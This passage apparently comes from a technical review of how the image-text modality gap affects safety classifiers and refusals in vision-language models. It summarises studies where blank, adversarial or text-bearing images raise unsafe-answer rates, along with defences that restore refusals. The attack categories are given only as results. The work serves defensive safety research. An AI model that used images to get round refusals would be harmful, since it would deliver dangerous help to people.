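| Weights | Constant | Shift in image scores | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (1, 0, 0.2) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 60% |
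| (1, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 100% |

No accuracy test on text could distinguish them, so the training method determines which one a developer gets.

### Why text training often produces suitable weights

Zhang and colleagues proved that a common training method gives weights orthogonal to the gap. Their proof covers classifiers trained on images, but the same argument works for text. Write each text embedding as y = p + tg, where p is orthogonal to g and t is the same for every text. If the labels ℓ and the vectors p both average zero, the average squared error of a classifier without a constant is

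$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot y-\ell)^2\big]=t^2(w\cdot g)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot p-\ell)^2\big]$$

The last term does not depend on the part of w along g, so weight there can only increase the error. Zhang and colleagues also include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which removes that part of w even if t is zero.

Real training can depart from these conditions in several ways:

- If only 1% of the texts are harmful, the labels do not average zero unless the developer centres them. A classifier without its own constant may then use the gap direction as a substitute. A separate constant that weight decay doesn't penalise avoids this.
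- Without weight decay, part of the random starting weights can remain along g.
- If harmful and harmless texts differ along g, the classifier has a reason to use that direction.
- If most harmful examples are images and most harmless ones are texts, a classifier trained on both can learn to detect the modality instead of the harm.

Even if a linear classifier's weight vector w is orthogonal to the mean gap g between image and text embeddings (w · g = 0), the classifier can give an image and its caption different scores, because the offset between their embeddings varies from pair to pair.

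### Moving classifiers between images and captions

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP embeddings of MSCOCO images or their captions to detect 80 kinds of object. They tested linear classifiers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can learn curved boundaries. They repeated the tests after centring each modality. The table gives F1 calculated over all labels together.

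| Classifier | Images, original | Images, centred | Captions, original | Captions, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on images | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.655 |
| Linear, trained on captions | 0.532 | 0.578 | 0.698 | 0.699 |
| MLP, trained on images | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.635 | 0.650 |
| MLP, trained on captions | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.707 |

The classifiers transferred far better than an untrained one, which scored about 0.07. Zhang and colleagues also report that the image-trained linear classifier made the same decision for an image and its caption 96% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach here because most of the 80 objects are absent from any given image, and even the untrained classifier was consistent 86% of the time.

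On images, the linear classifier trained on captions scored 0.196 below the one trained on images, and centring recovered only about a quarter of that difference. Centring had a larger effect on the loss, which also reflects how confident the errors are. It reduced the caption-trained classifier's loss from 0.157 to 0.066, compared with 0.050 for the image-trained classifier. The offset therefore distorted the caption-trained classifier's confidence much more than its yes-or-no decisions. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because captions leave out many of the objects in a picture.

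The ImageNet results more clearly separate the effect of the gap from that of poor training data. Zhang and colleagues made the training texts by putting 1,000 class names into 80 templates. A linear classifier trained on these texts was 99.7% accurate on similar texts but only 49.5% accurate on photographs, compared with 70.9% for a classifier trained on photographs. Centring raised the text-trained classifier's accuracy on photographs to only 50.5%, and it made an MLP slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the templates. A safety classifier trained on formulaic harmful sentences could fail on images for the same reason, and correcting the gap would help little.

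### Predicting failures on images from sentences

Zhang and colleagues use transfer in the opposite direction, from images to text, to find an image classifier's weaknesses with sentences. They tested the method on Waterbirds and on a set of coloured shapes in which all the training images showed orange triangles or green squares.

| Group | Accuracy predicted from sentences | Accuracy on images |
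|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Land birds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |

The sentences identified the worst groups in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues also count pink triangles as a correctly identified failure, but the classifier classified almost all of those images correctly.

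When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the sentences to sound more natural, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance on a dataset of faces rose from 0.21 to 0.57. The classifier and the embeddings of the photographs stayed the same, so a sentence-based audit can fail because of its prompts alone.

Further training on text about the weak groups also corrected some errors, raising accuracy on water birds on land from 32.3% to 55.6% without any new images. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) notes that the method works only for classifiers built on image-text embeddings and that someone has to list the attributes to test. The paper uses CLIP as a stand-in for other classifiers and a language model to suggest the attributes.

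### Image tokens in generative vision-language models

In a generative vision-language model, a vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns the image into many vectors called tokens. A small network called a projector then converts them into a form that the language model can process alongside word tokens. These image tokens can also lie far from the text tokens. This separation is related to the contrastive modality gap, but it involves many vectors per input instead of one image embedding and one text embedding, it changes from layer to layer, and the model does not use a cosine score to decide its answer.

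Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the separation with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR):

$$\text{MIR}=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{FD}(\alpha_kV_k,\alpha_kT_k)$$

Here V_k and T_k are the image and text tokens at layer k, and α_k rescales them so that text tokens have an average length of one. FD is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spread of the two sets. A higher MIR means images and text are farther apart.

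Across five open models, MIR had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, or 0.78 when MIR was measured before the final training stage. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a value above 0.88 for five models. The models also differ in their training data and design, so these correlations are weak evidence that the separation makes a model unsafe.

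Yang and colleagues then changed the separation directly. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty during pretraining, when only the projector is learning. For m image tokens v and n text tokens t from the same pair, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a-t_b\|^2=\|\bar v-\bar t\|^2+\text{var}(v)+\text{var}(t)$$

where var is the average squared distance of the tokens from their own mean. The text tokens are fixed at this stage, so the penalty both moves the image tokens toward the text and squeezes them together. Any benefit could come from either change.

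The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5. MoCa is another method that brings image and text tokens closer together. "Text only" refers to the underlying language model without images.

| Test | Text only | LLaVA-1.5 | With MoCa | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with web images | 26.1 | 68.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| Harmful requests with generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
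| Harmful requests with adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| Harmful requests written inside an image | 0.5 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Average of all seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 44.8 |

ReGap removed about 15% of the average difference between LLaVA-1.5 and its language model. It helped two other models more, reducing the average from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4, although the MiniGPT-4 figure covers only three tests. Combined with a more robust vision encoder, ReGap reduced LLaVA-1.5's average to 33.5%. This is still far above 12.4%, although Yang and colleagues describe their combined results as "on par with text-only LLMs".

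LLaVA-1.5 lost little of its ordinary ability. It scored lower on eight of ten general benchmarks, by at most 2.6 points, and higher on the other two.

### Blank images and lost refusals

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the content of an image affects how often a model answers unsafely. The study used harmful written questions that a model could answer without the picture, and replaced the picture with a blank image, a noisy version or a written caption. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

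| Added to the question | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Noisy image | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Nothing | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

A blank image increased unsafe answers about as much as a real one, so the content of the pictures alone does not explain the effect. The effect was smaller on a second set of questions, where the 7B model gave unsafe answers 21.5% of the time with an image and 12.7% without one.

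Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to a shift in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. Their correction, CMRM, adds the difference between two hidden states for the same question:

$$h^*=h_{\text{image}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

On the 7B model, the correction reduced unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2% with a difference calculated separately for each question, and to 5.4% with one direction for the whole dataset. Accuracy on science questions fell by about two points. A strength of α = 1 worked well, while α = 2 damaged the model's answers. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.3% for all 32 layers.

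*VLM-GUARD* (2025) uses 64 harmful and 64 harmless text questions to find a direction that separates the two kinds in the language model alone. When LLaVA-1.5 receives a question that falls on the harmful side, VLM-GUARD pushes the model's hidden states farther in the harmful direction. This defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 15% to 4% with text alone, and from 34% to 6% with a blank image added.

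### Whether these interventions show that the gap is the cause

The blank-image experiment is good evidence that adding image tokens can weaken refusals, but it doesn't show that the distance between image and text tokens is the reason. One alternative explanation is that developers train these models to answer questions about pictures, so any image might prompt them to answer instead of refusing.

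The CMRM results have a similar problem. On harmful questions, the text-only state usually leads to a refusal and the blank-image state often does not. The difference between them therefore includes a change toward refusal as well as any change due to modality. For a question with a blank image, a full-strength correction exactly restores the text-only state, so it was almost guaranteed to succeed there. A cleaner test would calculate the difference from harmless questions only and then measure refusals of harmful ones.

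VLM-GUARD is even weaker evidence about the gap, because its direction increases refusal whatever the modality. It also cut successful attacks when there was no image. On a set of harmful requests that depended on their images, a simple reminder to behave responsibly reduced successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5 from 72% to 10% without editing the model's hidden states. VLM-GUARD reduced them to 6%.

ReGap comes closer to a causal test, but its effect depended heavily on where the penalty on image-text separation was applied. With web images, applying it to the input tokens reduced unsafe answers from 68.3% to 52.0%, while applying it to the first three layers or the last layer left about 63%. With generated images, the penalties on deeper layers slightly increased unsafe answers. If separation anywhere in the model were the main cause of unsafe answers, the penalties on deeper layers should have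 helped more, provided they did reduce separation.

A model can also notice a danger in an image and fail to act on it. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the image (*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*). In 37% of the 200 failures they examined from Qwen3-VL, a recent open model, the answer seemed to ignore the danger in the image. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous element without recognising that helping might be unsafe. For example, it identified a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts.

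Xiao and colleagues also found that harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text tokens, while image tokens with a harmful meaning received 3.0% of the attention given to image tokens. The two percentages are not directly comparable because an image usually contains many more tokens than a short question. Still, weak attention to harmful image content is a plausible cause, and centring would not necessarily fix it.

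### Text-trained directions applied to images

The effect of an offset is easier to test in a detector than in a model's own refusals. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) subtracted the average hidden state of harmless texts that a model answered from that of harmful texts that it refused. Projecting a new input onto the resulting direction works like a linear classifier. Their method, MARS, strengthens refusal when the projection is positive.

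In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the average hidden state for randomly coloured images, which contain no objects and require no safety labels. The table shows how often three models refused to describe images, with and without this correction.

| Model | Unsafe images, no intervention | Safe images, MARS | Unsafe images, MARS | Safe images, MARS without centring | Unsafe images, MARS without centring |
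|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 43.3% | 4.0% | 26.4% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 72.8% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% | 7.3% | 68.1% | 99.2% | 97.1% |

Without centring, Molmo2 refused almost every image, safe or unsafe, which is the strongest evidence here that an offset can ruin a text-trained detector. The offset made images look more like refused text, yet without intervention the models rarely refused unsafe images. A simple shift away from refusal therefore cannot explain the lack of refusals, at least in Gemma 3.

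MARS also worked on Qwen3-VL, which refused 78.5% of unsafe images and 2.2% of safe ones. The same model's refusal rate on unsafe videos with harmless questions rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's reached only 11.9%. MARS reduced the newer Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 50.8% to 38.2%. *SGM* (2025) found a related problem with a different text-derived intervention, after which LLaVA-1.5 tended to end its answers too early.

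### Detectors for images and speech

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for layers where different modalities already have similar representations. For each layer, they calculated the U-Score, the average cosine similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched pairs:

$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\cos(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(x_i,y_j)$$

The best layer was 22 of 28 for images and captions in the model Molmo, and 21 of 32 for speech and transcripts in LLaMA-Omni. A high U-Score means that matching content is easy to recognise, but the gap can still be large, because adding the same amount to every cross-modal similarity does not change the score.

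Verma and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the chosen layer. It detected 95.4% of harmful requests in six tests that combined images with text, and 79.7% in tests that hid encrypted requests inside images. For speech, they compared it with a text version of OMNIGUARD built on a different, much larger model:

| Test | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.4% | 93.3% |
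| Simple Safety Tests | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| SaladBench | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity Jigsaw | 82.0% | 93.2% |
| AdvBench | 98.9% | 90.0% |

These results show that middle and late layers contain enough information to detect harm in several modalities, but not that a text-trained classifier transfers to images, because Verma and colleagues trained the image classifier on image-text pairs and the speech classifier on synthetic speech. Most of the tests measure how many harmful requests a classifier catches, so they reveal little about false alarms.

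In some of the image tests, the written request is itself harmful, so a classifier could succeed without using the image. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) warns that researchers often report the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, without checking what information it relies on. Harmful wording can't explain all of OMNIGUARD's success, because it also caught 92.2% of cases in VLSBench, where the text seems harmless. But the harmless training examples all came from one dataset, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that dataset's style.

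### How far images and text share the same internal signals

Some studies find little or no difference between modalities inside these models. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) reports no gap between text and images in the activations of small open models, and none for speech once it is intelligible. Two of the most capable models also retrieved facts from legible images of text exactly as accurately as from ordinary text, with up to 48 facts at a time, but their accuracy fell sharply when the images were blurred. This is strong evidence that there is little or no gap for images of clear text, but matching performance on text is harder when a model must recognise a danger that an image shows without words. A model can also read a harmful request correctly and still fail to refuse it.

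*SafeNexus* (2026) describes safety-related neurons that text, images and audio all activate. These neurons activated weakly at first and more strongly for all three modalities after extra training. The resulting defence also reduced successful video attacks without further adaptation.

The results for unmodified models are less favourable. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found that layers 9 to 20 of Llama 3.2 Vision clearly separated harmful from harmless text, but did not significantly separate harmful from harmless images. A detector built on those layers could work well on text but miss harmful images.

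Whitening activations, which puts features on a common scale and removes correlations between them, can reveal signals that a simple comparison misses. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) classified emotions in text, audio and images by finding the nearest class average. Accuracy was only 24–40% with raw activations, where one or two dominant directions hid the differences between emotions, but rose above 90% after whitening.

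### Testing a text-trained detector before using it on images

A drop in accuracy on images does not by itself show that modality is the cause. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained safety probes on one text dataset and tested them on another. AUC fell from 0.878–0.931 to 0.669–0.840, and a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first dataset caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in the second. Both datasets were text, so a text-trained classifier that did equally badly on images might be failing because the data is unfamiliar.

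An operator should therefore first test the detector on text from a different source. The screenshot test suggested for search logs can then isolate the effect of modality. Adding a blank image to each prompt shows whether having any image at all changes the scores. If images shift all the scores by a similar amount, centring or a new threshold should fix most of the problem. If the scores for harmful and harmless images still overlap after centring, the detector probably needs labelled images.
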